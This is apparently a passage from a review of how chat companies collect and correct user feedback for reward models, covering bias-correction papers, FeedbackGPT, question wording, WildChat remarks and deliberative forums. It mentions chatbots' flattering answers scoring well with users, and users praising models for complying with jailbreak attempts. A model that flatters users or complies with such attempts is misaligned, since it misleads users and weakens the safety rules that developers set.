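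In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco try to correct for both kinds of unevenness. Their software groups prompts into topics by meaning. A hierarchical Bayesian model then estimates satisfaction and the two propensities for each topic. The model is hierarchical because topics share information, so an estimate based on only three ratings moves towards the average of the other topics. It is Bayesian because the analyst supplies priors, which are ranges of values that seem plausible before looking at the data.

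They tested it on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. Answers that scored 7 or more out of 10 counted as satisfying, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. The researchers hid the scores, then simulated clicks. In each topic, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of the time, and dissatisfied users were more likely to rate, by a factor that varied by topic, up to a set maximum. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true rate, in percentage points.

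| Maximum factor | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 2.5 | 18 | 36 | 43 |
| Weighting by each topic's rating rate | 0.2 | 12 | 25 | 31 |
| Hierarchical model, weak priors | 11 | 24 | 33 | 36 |
| Hierarchical model, informed priors | 12.5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 13 |

The paper's abstract summarises this as an error of 25 to 43 points for the plain average and 4 to 13 for the model with informed priors. The 25 looks like a misprint for 2.5, where the detailed results start. The abstract also gives 22 to 33 points for models with weak priors. That range covers four versions at a maximum factor of 10, and some did better or worse at other settings.

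The informed priors therefore help a lot when dissatisfied users are much more likely to click than satisfied ones. In the first column, where they aren't, the correction makes things worse because it adjusts for a bias that isn't there.

### Where the informed priors come from

Under the priors, satisfied users rate about 7% of the time, and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. In the simulation, satisfied users' propensity to rate averaged 7% across topics, and dissatisfied users were typically about 3.2 times as likely to rate when the maximum factor was set to 10. The model therefore started close to the true values of two of its three unknowns. The experiment shows that a good guess about the propensities gives a good estimate of satisfaction, which the formula above already implies.

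Morandi and Viswanathan say that a company can estimate the priors from its dashboard by assuming, for this purpose only, that about half of all answers satisfy. The ratio of the propensities is then the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. In the 1,000-answer example that is 20/8 = 2.5, but the true ratio is 10. Putting 2.5 into the formula gives 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 satisfied answer for every unsatisfied one, or 50% satisfied. For a single pool of ratings, this method always returns 50% because it assumes 50% at the start.

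They deny that this is circular. Their priors are deliberately wide, and they calculate that the error stays tolerable for any true satisfaction rate between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than any commercial product needs. The chatbot in the example, at 80%, would fall outside it. Wide priors do keep the model from producing narrow but wrong estimates. In 50 repeats of the simulation, its 95% interval always contained the true rate. But the typical interval was about 40 percentage points wide, so a company would learn only that satisfaction is between, say, 37% and 77%.

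The software also set aside 49% of the conversations when sorting them into topics, because they didn't belong to any dense enough group. Unusual requests probably go wrong more often than common ones. If so, the estimate covers only the easier half of the traffic.

Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a real deployment where 34% of ratings were positive and the "recovered true quality" was 83%. By the formula, dissatisfied users would have had to be about 9.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. Their source is *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which companies release so that nobody else can patent an idea. Its abstract gives no figures and names no product. Morandi co-wrote both papers, but the later one doesn't explain how anyone established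 the 83%. The word "recovered" suggests that the figure came from a correction and not an independent measurement. The 83% also lies outside the 30% to 70% range that Morandi and Viswanathan treat as generous.

### Correcting a reward model

A company can use a more accurate average rating to judge how its product is doing. The correction can improve training only if it differs between answers, because it changes their ranking only when users are more likely to rate some answers than others.

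*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, by a team from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and several universities, corrects the scores of individual answers. Its method, ImplicitRM, is for signals that can only be positive, such as copying an answer to the clipboard. Meta's hearts would qualify, but a company would have to leave out thumbs-down clicks or handle them separately.

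The researchers assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. This divides the answers into four groups:

| Group | User likes the answer | User is inclined to act | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

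These are groups of prompt-answer pairs, not types of people. The same user may like both a list of dates and a consoling message, but copy the list and do nothing with the message.

Two small networks on top of a fixed language model estimate the probabilities. One predicts $p$, the chance that the user likes the answer, and becomes the reward model. The other predicts $t$, the chance that the user is inclined to act. If the user didn't copy the answer, the chance that they liked it anyway is

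$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Suppose the first network predicts that 80% of users would like an answer that was not copied. If people seldom copy that kind of answer ($t = 0.1$), the formula lowers the estimate only to 78%. If they usually copy it ($t = 0.9$), the estimate falls to 29%. ImplicitRM trains with cross-entropy as usual but uses these percentages as labels where the simpler method would use 0. It then recalculates them with the improved networks and repeats the process.

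The paper proves that the resulting loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. It doesn't prove that training will find the correct ones, and the copies alone don't determine them. If people copy an answer 8% of the time, perhaps 80% like it and 10% of those copy it, or perhaps 10% like it and 80% of those copy it. The two networks are also interchangeable in the calculation, so if they swapped outputs, the fit to the log would be just as good, but the "reward model" would be scoring answers by how readily people copy them.

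The problem in the chatbot example also arises with one signal instead of two. Bekker and Davis explain that missing labels may mean good examples are rare or that people rarely label them. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) calls it "clearly impossible in general" to recover both each item's quality and its propensity to be labeled from such data.

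With extra assumptions, the data can determine both how likely a user is to like an answer and how likely a user who likes it is to click, which is called the propensity. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that this works if each probability follows a logistic curve and the two curves have different parameters, although somebody still has to know which curve is which because the two are interchangeable in the data. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) considers the assumption that some items at every level of propensity are certainly good. If everybody likes a correct currency conversion and 5% of users copy it, then the propensity for answers of that kind is 5%. A company can't check either paper's assumption against the clicks.

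### How ImplicitRM did in tests

The researchers used three public datasets with known ratings and simulated the copying. They measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model could predict, where 1 would be perfect:

| Dataset | Missing copy treated as a dislike | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
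| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The method does much better than treating every answer a user didn't copy as disliked, and modestly better than the best earlier methods. Most of those methods assume that people are equally likely to act on every answer they like.

How the researchers simulated copying may explain why the earlier methods came so close. According to the paper's appendix, the chance that a user acted depended only on whether the answer was good, and the researchers then hid or revealed copies of good answers at random to reach a chosen rate. Every good answer, whether a terse formula or a friendly explanation, therefore had the same chance of being copied, so the experiments left out the unevenness that ImplicitRM is meant to correct.

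The researchers also ran an ablation test, in which they disabled part of the method by freezing the network that estimates $t$. This test can't show whether propensities vary between answers. The results got worse, and the researchers concluded that propensities did vary, but a frozen network supplies a poor estimate even if the true value is constant.

The measure in the table is also biased towards correction. The simulated copies were a random sample of the good answers, so the uncorrected model's scores should be too low but in roughly the right order. That model can therefore predict the labels badly and still do little harm in training.

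For that reason, the reinforcement learning results are more persuasive. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on rewards from each method, then had another model judge its replies to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. With the uncorrected reward model, 84% of replies were safe, compared with 91% for the best earlier method and 93% for ImplicitRM. So correction can improve a trained model's behaviour, at least where the missing feedback follows such a simple pattern.

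Real reactions are also much scarcer than those in the tests. The researchers varied the share of good answers that were copied from 90% down to 10%, and ImplicitRM's advantage over the uncorrected model grew as copies became rarer. At Meta, about one message in a thousand got a heart. Even if only half of all messages were good, only 0.2% of the good ones would have received a heart, one-fiftieth of the lowest rate tested.

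### What a company has to add

Each of these methods needs information that the volunteered clicks don't contain. *Multi-rubric Models for Ordinal Spatial Data with Application to Online Ratings* (2017) suggests a pilot study in which people rate items they would normally skip. A chat company could do the same by picking conversations at random and asking the users to rate them.

Some of the users asked won't reply, but this skews the result less than it does with optional buttons. Suppose the company in the first example asks 1,000 randomly chosen users, of whom 800 are satisfied. If 30% of the satisfied users and 40% of the dissatisfied ones reply, it gets 240 positive and 80 negative replies, or 75% approval. That is 5 points below the true figure of 80%, compared with 51 points below for the thumbs.

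TikTok has used such requests on a large scale. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys that appear between videos and ask whether the viewer liked a recent one or found it inappropriate. A model predicts how likely each person is to reply, largely from how often they have replied before, and TikTok gives more weight to replies from people who seldom answer. After launch, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, but those figures are for the whole survey system, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed. The weights depend on the person and the video but not on the person's opinion of it, so they can correct for some people answering fewer surveys than others, but not for annoyed viewers being more likely to reply than contented ones with the same history.

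A company could also pay reviewers to grade a random sample of conversations. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing their estimate with a small set of such trusted labels. Reviewers don't skip dull conversations, but they judge by their own standards and may mark down an answer that suited the user or flattery that the user enjoyed. Both are errors if the company wants to know what users felt, but marking down flattery is an advantage if it wants good answers.

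About 700 random ratings would be enough to estimate an overall satisfaction rate of 80% to within 3 points either way. Correcting a reward model takes far more, because the company needs to know how the propensities vary with the kind of answer. Reaching the same precision for fifty kinds would take 35,000 ratings, and the company would first have to decide what the kinds are. A company that didn't think to separate terse answers from friendly ones would miss the bias in the spreadsheet example, however many ratings it collected.

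It would also have to repeat the exercise. Morandi and Viswanathan expect the propensities to carry over from one model to the next as long as the buttons stay the same, but that seems optimistic. People may stop clicking thumbs-up on working code once they take it for granted, as may have happened with Claude. Training on the corrected rewards also changes the answers, and users may be more or less likely to rate answers in a new style, by an amount nobody has measured.

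### Information that no weight can restore

Even if a company did all this and learned every propensity exactly, it would know what share of users would have clicked thumbs-up on each answer if everybody had clicked, but not their reasons. A thumbs-down weighted to count as ten dissatisfied users doesn't show whether the facts were wrong or the tone was rude, and the ten may have had different complaints.

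Nor would it know what users thought later, and flattery would still score well if most people enjoyed it.

Some people have no chance of giving a rating, such as users who never click on anything and employees whose accounts have no buttons. Schnabel and colleagues' proof doesn't cover them, because it requires every propensity to be above zero. The company can give extra weight to ratings from people who resemble these non-raters, assuming that similar people have similar opinions, and can test that assumption by asking a few of the non-raters for theirs. People who never use the chatbot aren't in the log, so the company would have to look for them elsewhere.

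## Redesigning how users give feedback

Statistical weighting can't recover the reason for a thumbs-down, but a company can change the interface so that users give reasons. Researchers have added tools for detailed comments, reworded the question that people answer, and collected complaints that users already type to chatbots. They have trained models on data from only some of these methods.

### Why people give chatbots poor feedback

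For *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about chatbot conversations that had gone wrong. (The lead author is not the Sharma who led the Claude study.) Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, had mostly used chatbots for simpler tasks, such as asking factual questions and learning languages.

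In this study, "feedback" means what a user tells the chatbot during a conversation to get a better answer, not a rating for the company. The researchers do hope that companies will train on this feedback.

After a bad answer, people usually repeated or rephrased the request. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another chatbot or did the work themselves. Giving up was especially common among the inexperienced users. Some of them hadn't known they could give feedback, a problem Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey had also found.

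The researchers grouped the obstacles into four barriers, using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation: be relevant, be truthful, be clear, and give the right amount of information. In each barrier, a failure by the chatbot leads the user to give worse feedback.

| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Restarts the chat or gives up |
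| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Skips the checking and accepts the answer |
| Communication | Doesn't ask what an unclear request means | Struggles to put the problem into words |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out or makes changes nobody requested | Writes little more than "try again" |

The most common complaint, made by ten of the 16 interviewees, was that chatbots lost the context. The count of four barriers is less informative, because the researchers coded every sentence of the interviews against Grice's four maxims, so a fifth barrier would have been hard to find. An obvious candidate is doubt about whether anyone at the company will act on a comment.

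### FeedbackGPT's seven tools

To lower the barriers, the researchers built FeedbackGPT, a GPT-4o chat interface with extra feedback tools. The paper's introduction mentions six tools, but its system description lists seven. The last column of this table, which applies Davis's framework, is not from the paper.

| Tool | What it does | Barrier | Mechanism or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline comments | The user highlights a passage as good or bad and comments on it | Common ground | Encourages verdicts on part of an answer |
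| Undo and redo | The user returns to an earlier state of the conversation | Common ground | Removes a refusal |
| Feedback huddle | The model asks questions in a side panel until a vague complaint becomes an instruction | Communication, informativeness | Requests detail; helps with dexterity |
| Quick actions | One tap inserts a reusable instruction | Informativeness | Encourages fuller instructions; helps with dexterity |
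| Feedback evaluation | The system suggests clearer wording before the user sends a message | Communication | Requests clarity; helps with dexterity |
| Explanation | The model describes how it interpreted the feedback | Verifiability | Helps with perception |
| Split view | Two versions of an answer appear side by side | Verifiability | Encourages comparison; helps with perception |

Inline comments differ most from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because they let a user praise one part of an answer and criticise another. The undo button restores an earlier state of the conversation, so it wouldn't let someone correct a rating they gave by mistake.

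None of the tools changes legitimacy, because they give users no say in what a company does with their comments. One participant complained about leaving comments for the model but never getting any back. Sharma and colleagues recommend showing people how their feedback is used, arguing that people give more of it when they see a benefit, but FeedbackGPT has no such feature.

### What 20 people did with the tools

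Twenty people from technology companies and universities each did one writing task with ordinary ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, in random order. They spent at least 20 minutes on each. The tasks, such as applying for a fellowship or proposing improvements to their neighbourhood, drew on personal experience, so the chatbot needed information from the user to do well.

The researchers then coded every message in which a user evaluated, corrected or guided the chatbot's work.

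| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback messages that refer to the goal | 32% | 58% | Yes |
| Feedback messages that say what to change | 66% | 91% | Yes |
| Feedback messages that are clearly worded | 78% | 85% | No |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 | Yes |
| Users' rating of the output, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 | No |
| Users' rating of their own productivity, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 | No |

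The increase in messages that say what to change is the most certain result, at 25 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9 points. The increase for goals is about as large, but its margin of error is more than twice as wide.

The extra length is harder to interpret. When a user highlights a passage, FeedbackGPT adds it to the user's message along with the comment. The researchers don't say whether their count includes these passages. If the count does include them, some of the extra characters are the chatbot's words. The researchers also conclude that people gave feedback more frequently, but they report the length of messages, not the number.

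Participants gave better feedback but described a higher mental load, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. They rated the resulting texts no higher than the ones they wrote with ChatGPT. Nobody else graded the texts, so it is unclear whether the richer comments improved even the output of the chatbot that received them.

The sessions were also a weak test of the problem interviewees had complained about most, the chatbot losing track of the goal. This happened in fewer than 4% of turns in both systems, but the one-hour sessions were too short to include conversations that drift for hours.

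Unlike volunteers in an experiment, few ordinary users may be willing to open a side panel to discuss a complaint. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, far fewer respondents had written a comment than had clicked a thumb. More demanding tools could also make the selection bias worse. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely as satisfied ones to click a thumb but twenty times as likely to write a comment, the comments overrepresent dissatisfied users more than the clicks do, even though each comment contains more information.

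One clear advantage of a comment over a thumb for training is that it often produces two answers to the same request, one before the comment and one after. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on such pairs, and on the highlights and huddle conversations, but haven't done so.

### Changing the question

An easier redesign is to change the question users are asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple delivery game. Participants learned that each move of a vehicle lost 1 point, each coin earned 1 and reaching the goal earned 50. They then chose the one they preferred from each pair of short routes, and an algorithm estimated the point values from their choices alone.

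To do so, it has to assume something about how people choose. Under one assumption, they prefer the route that has scored more points so far:

$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \sigma(G_1 - G_2)$$

Here $G$ is the number of points scored along a route, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Under another assumption, people prefer the route with less regret, meaning fewer points lost through bad decisions:

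$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \sigma(R_2 - R_1), \qquad R = V_{\text{start}} - (G + V_{\text{end}})$$

$V$ is the highest score still obtainable from a position. This version of regret applies to a game without chance events.

Suppose the vehicle is 10 moves from the goal, so the best possible score is 50 − 10 = 40. Route 1 collects three coins while driving three squares away from the goal. It scores 0 and leaves at most 37 points to gain, so its regret is 3. Route 2 drives three squares towards the goal. It scores −3 but leaves 43 points to gain, so its regret is 0. A person who compares the points scored so far will choose Route 1 about 95% of the time, and a person who compares regret will choose Route 2 about 95% of the time, even though both value coins and the goal the same. An algorithm that makes the wrong assumption about how people choose could conclude that coins matter more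 than the goal.

Chat has similar cases. A chatbot that asks how many guests are coming to a party hasn't produced any of the plan yet, but it is in a better position to write it. Someone who rates the progress so far will mark the question down, while someone who rates the decision to ask may not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that chat models' training mostly treats each answer as a single step, which removes the difference between the two kinds of rating. They expect their methods to matter more for training on long conversations.

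Researchers tried to steer people towards one way of choosing or the other, then checked whether the rewards the algorithm learned led to near-perfect play more often.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Effect on choices | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Clear shift towards the displayed measure | Better for both measures |
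| Taught people to judge by points or by regret | 10 | Clear shift towards the method taught | Better for regret, worse for points |
| Gave the same lessons, then switched to a new game | 10 | Shift for points only | Better for both |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small shift for points only | Better for both |
| Reworded the question in a game with chance events | 10 | No significant shift in the intended direction | Better for one wording, mixed for the other |

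The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on choices. In the game with chance events, a question meant to encourage a third way of choosing instead moved people towards choosing based on regret.

The results for wording are suggestive at best. The significance tests compare individual choices, and each person made dozens. With nine or ten people in a group, one or two unusual participants could produce a difference that looks significant. The evidence was strongest for displaying the points, but a chat company can't copy that method because it would need to know the true value of each answer before asking anyone to rate it.

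In one of the failed cases, people who had learned to judge by points did so more consistently, which matched the algorithm's assumptions better, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from their choices. The researchers attribute this to non-identifiability, meaning that several sets of points could explain the same choices.

### Recording a judgment or steering it

If rewording a question changes the answer, the new wording may be influencing people's judgments as well as recording them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That is believable in a game where the researchers have told everyone what a coin is worth, but users of a chat product aren't given values to apply. If they rate a flattering answer highly when asked whether it was helpful and poorly when asked whether it was honest, the company can't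 tell which rating is closer to what they want. It could also choose whichever question makes its product look better.

Leaving the interface alone doesn't avoid the problem. In the experiment with a new game, people who had received no special lessons and saw the neutral question chose more by regret than by points, so that question suited one algorithm better than another. Thumbs buttons come without a question, so one user may rate whether the answer was true and another whether it was pleasant.

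Telling people what their feedback is for can change it too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people often adjusted their answers when they believed the answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A user who enjoys flattery might then click thumbs-down on a flattering reply because they don't want chatbots to flatter people. The click wouldn't show that the user enjoyed the reply, but it would arguably be a better guide for training.

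In FeedbackGPT's huddle, the model that wrote the answer also asks the questions that shape the complaint. It could lead a user from "this argument is wrong" to "make the second paragraph shorter", which is specific and easy to act on but isn't what the user meant. The researchers would code this as an improvement. They could detect the problem by asking users to write down their objection before opening the huddle, then comparing it with the feedback they end up giving.

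### Feedback in users' own words

People also give feedback without any special feature, by telling the chatbot what was wrong with its answer. Much of the research on these remarks uses WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing them.

Sharma and colleagues report that only 38,992 of 1.02 million conversations, less than 4%, contained feedback. They cite *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) for the figure, but that paper's tables have different numbers. The tables cover 148,715 conversations in which the user wrote more than once. GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction in 5,447 of these and dissatisfaction in 13,582, which is about 12.8% if no conversation had both. Most WildChat conversations end after one answer, so including them makes feedback look rarer than it is among people who had a chance to give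 it.

Even 12.8% is probably too low. In a check of 50 conversations, GPT-4 caught only 48% of the dissatisfied messages that human annotators had identified. *WildReward* examined 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection and classed 17% as negative, 1% as positive and the rest as neutral. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and a public comparison site, and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They counted requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, because the first answer had left something out. Much of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from how they define feedback.

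By any of these counts, remarks are far more common than heart reactions on Meta AI. They are also mostly complaints. In the *WildReward* sample, 94% of the messages that contained feedback were negative, whereas 80% of the thumbs in the Claude study were thumbs-up. The products, users and years differ, so the interface can't explain the whole contrast, but it plausibly contributes. In Davis's terms, the text box encourages complaints and only allows praise, because a typed complaint may get the user a better answer within seconds, while typed praise gets them nothing.

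Typed remarks collect feedback from some people who would never click a button, but they don't remove the selection bias. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their data over-represent dissatisfied users. Someone who gives up after one bad answer leaves neither a remark nor a rating.

### Whether training on remarks helps

Shi and colleagues turned the complaints into pairs of answers. They had GPT-4 summarise what the user seemed to want, such as a shorter reply, and then write a new answer with that summary in its instructions. They labelled the new answer as preferred and the one that had drawn the complaint as rejected. They then trained three small open models to imitate the preferred answers, and afterwards trained them on the pairs with DPO.

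The models improved. The length-adjusted win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares models' answers, rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. But Phi 3 also reached 32.5% after training on GPT-4's answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, with no remarks from users, so about three quarters of the gain was possible without them. Qwen 2 did slightly better without users' remarks (40.6%) than with them (39.4%).

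Shi and colleagues have stronger evidence from a second version of the experiment, in which each model wrote its own preferred answers. All three models did better with the users' remarks than with UltraFeedback; Qwen 2, for example, scored 42.6% with the remarks and 38.3% with UltraFeedback. However, the prompts differed as well as the feedback, so the improvement might have come from training on real users' requests rather than on their remarks.

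Liu and colleagues separated these effects. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the ones in the logs, write new answers to random requests and to requests that had drawn complaints. It answered the second set twice, once from scratch and once with the complaint in view. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate each set of answers. For comparison, they also used KTO to train on the old answers, with each labelled good or bad according to the user's remark. These are the scores for the WildChat data:

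| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Old answers labelled good or bad | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

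The last two rows show that adding the content of complaints helped both models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. It hurt both on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, and Vicuna ended up worse than before training. Adding the content also lowered both WildBench scores when the data came from the comparison site.

This is good evidence that more detailed feedback can produce a worse model, at least with this method. The method may be the problem, because Liu and colleagues trained the models to give the revised answer in reply to the original request. If a user asks for a summary of a report and then complains that it should have been suitable for children, the model learns to write for children when nobody has mentioned them. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes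 may follow clear instructions less closely.

Praise has a different problem, which is that users sometimes give it to a chatbot for complying with harmful requests. On the comparison site, the requests that led to praise were lower in quality and slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read them and found many attempts at jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its safety rules. Users praised the chatbot for complying and encouraged it to continue. *WildReward* describes the reverse case, in which a model rightly refuses a request and the user complains. Shi and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep its preferred answers safe, but they admit this is not foolproof.

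### Which redesigns have reached a trained model

Of these redesigns, only typed remarks have been used to train a chat model, with mixed results. The experiments on displayed information, lessons and wording produced a learned reward, but for a vehicle on a grid rather than a chat model. The delayed feedback in *RLHS* improved trained models, though the consequences were simulated. FeedbackGPT's tools changed what 20 people wrote, but no one has trained a model on that feedback.

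None of this work compares a redesigned interface with ordinary thumbs on real users and then trains models on the feedback from each. A company could do that by randomly giving some users thumbs, others inline comments, and others a specific question such as "Did this solve your problem?" It would then train a separate reward model on each group's feedback. The groups should contain equal numbers of users, not equal numbers of ratings, so that an interface that discourages feedback produces less training data. The company would also need a measure of success that none of the interfaces collects. For programming questions, it could check whether the code still worked a week later.

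### From rating answers to setting the rules

Cooper and Zafiroglu think that even a perfect feedback form would be inadequate, because people would still be commenting only on a model's outputs. A teacher could use inline comments to mark every weak sentence in a chatbot's essay, but would have nowhere on the form to ask whether the company should offer essay writing to schoolchildren at all. By the time anyone can comment on an output, the company has already built the product.

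They first consider deliberation, in which people discuss a question, hear each other's reasons and may change their minds. They mention several experiments. OpenAI funded research on "democratic inputs" to AI, Meta held Community Forums on rules for generative AI, and Google held discussions with historically under-represented groups in the United States for its STELA project. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic used a deliberative process to draft a constitution for Claude.

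A constitution in this sense is a list of written principles. In the basic method, as Shi and colleagues describe it, a model revises its own answers to fit the principles, so one principle can affect answers that no user rates. Suppose a group agrees that a chatbot should point out serious flaws in a plan even when the user is excited about it. Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, that principle would come with a reason, and it would count against the flattering answer to a bad business idea no matter how many thumbs-up such answers receive.

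Deliberation changes several affordances that Cooper and Zafiroglu found in ChatGPT's interface. People don't need to have a conversation with the chatbot first, so those who have never used it can take part. Groups can give feedback collectively, and participants can revise their views after hearing something new.

Scale is the obvious difficulty. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that participatory projects in computing have mostly worked with one or a few communities, while a chatbot is open to almost anyone with an internet connection. Discussion is also slow, and no forum could get through as many messages as Meta's heart model was trained on. This matters less if the forum writes principles instead of labelling answers. Developers can use thumbs to find where users are unhappy, then ask a forum how much users' happiness should count against accuracy. OpenAI made that decision internally in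 April 2025, when it chose the weight of the thumbs reward.

A forum is not necessarily more representative than a set of clicks, because it may attract people with free time and strong opinions, as feedback forms do. Its organisers at least know who is taking part and can invite people who are missing, but a few hundred participants can't represent all the countries and professions of the product's users.

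Cooper and Zafiroglu's main objection is that most of these experiments, though not Google's, assume that agreement is possible and desirable. Communities can hold values that are difficult to reconcile, and refusing to agree is a legitimate part of democracy. A company that organises the discussion may also have a commercial interest in announcing a consensus. Because the discussions concern how a model should answer, participants have little influence over earlier decisions.

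Cooper and Zafiroglu want lasting institutions more than one-off events, and they call the work of building and maintaining them "infrastructuring". Organisations that represent the people a model is likely to affect would have a continuing role, beginning with workshops in fields such as education, healthcare and journalism. Those fields could develop shared technical resources, norms and forms of governance. Cooper and Zafiroglu concede that nobody has yet worked out how to fund this, carry local conclusions over to other regions, or turn them into something developers can use.

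Their argument is mainly about who should have power, and their survey can't support or refute it. They offer no evidence that a model shaped by such institutions would be more accurate or less sycophantic than one trained on clicks. They could reply that this is the wrong standard, since people have a claim to influence technology that affects them even if their influence doesn't raise a benchmark score. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what to do when those people disagree. If teachers want a chatbot to refuse to write essays and students want it to help, lasting institutions would let both groups make their case, but someone would still have to choose between them.
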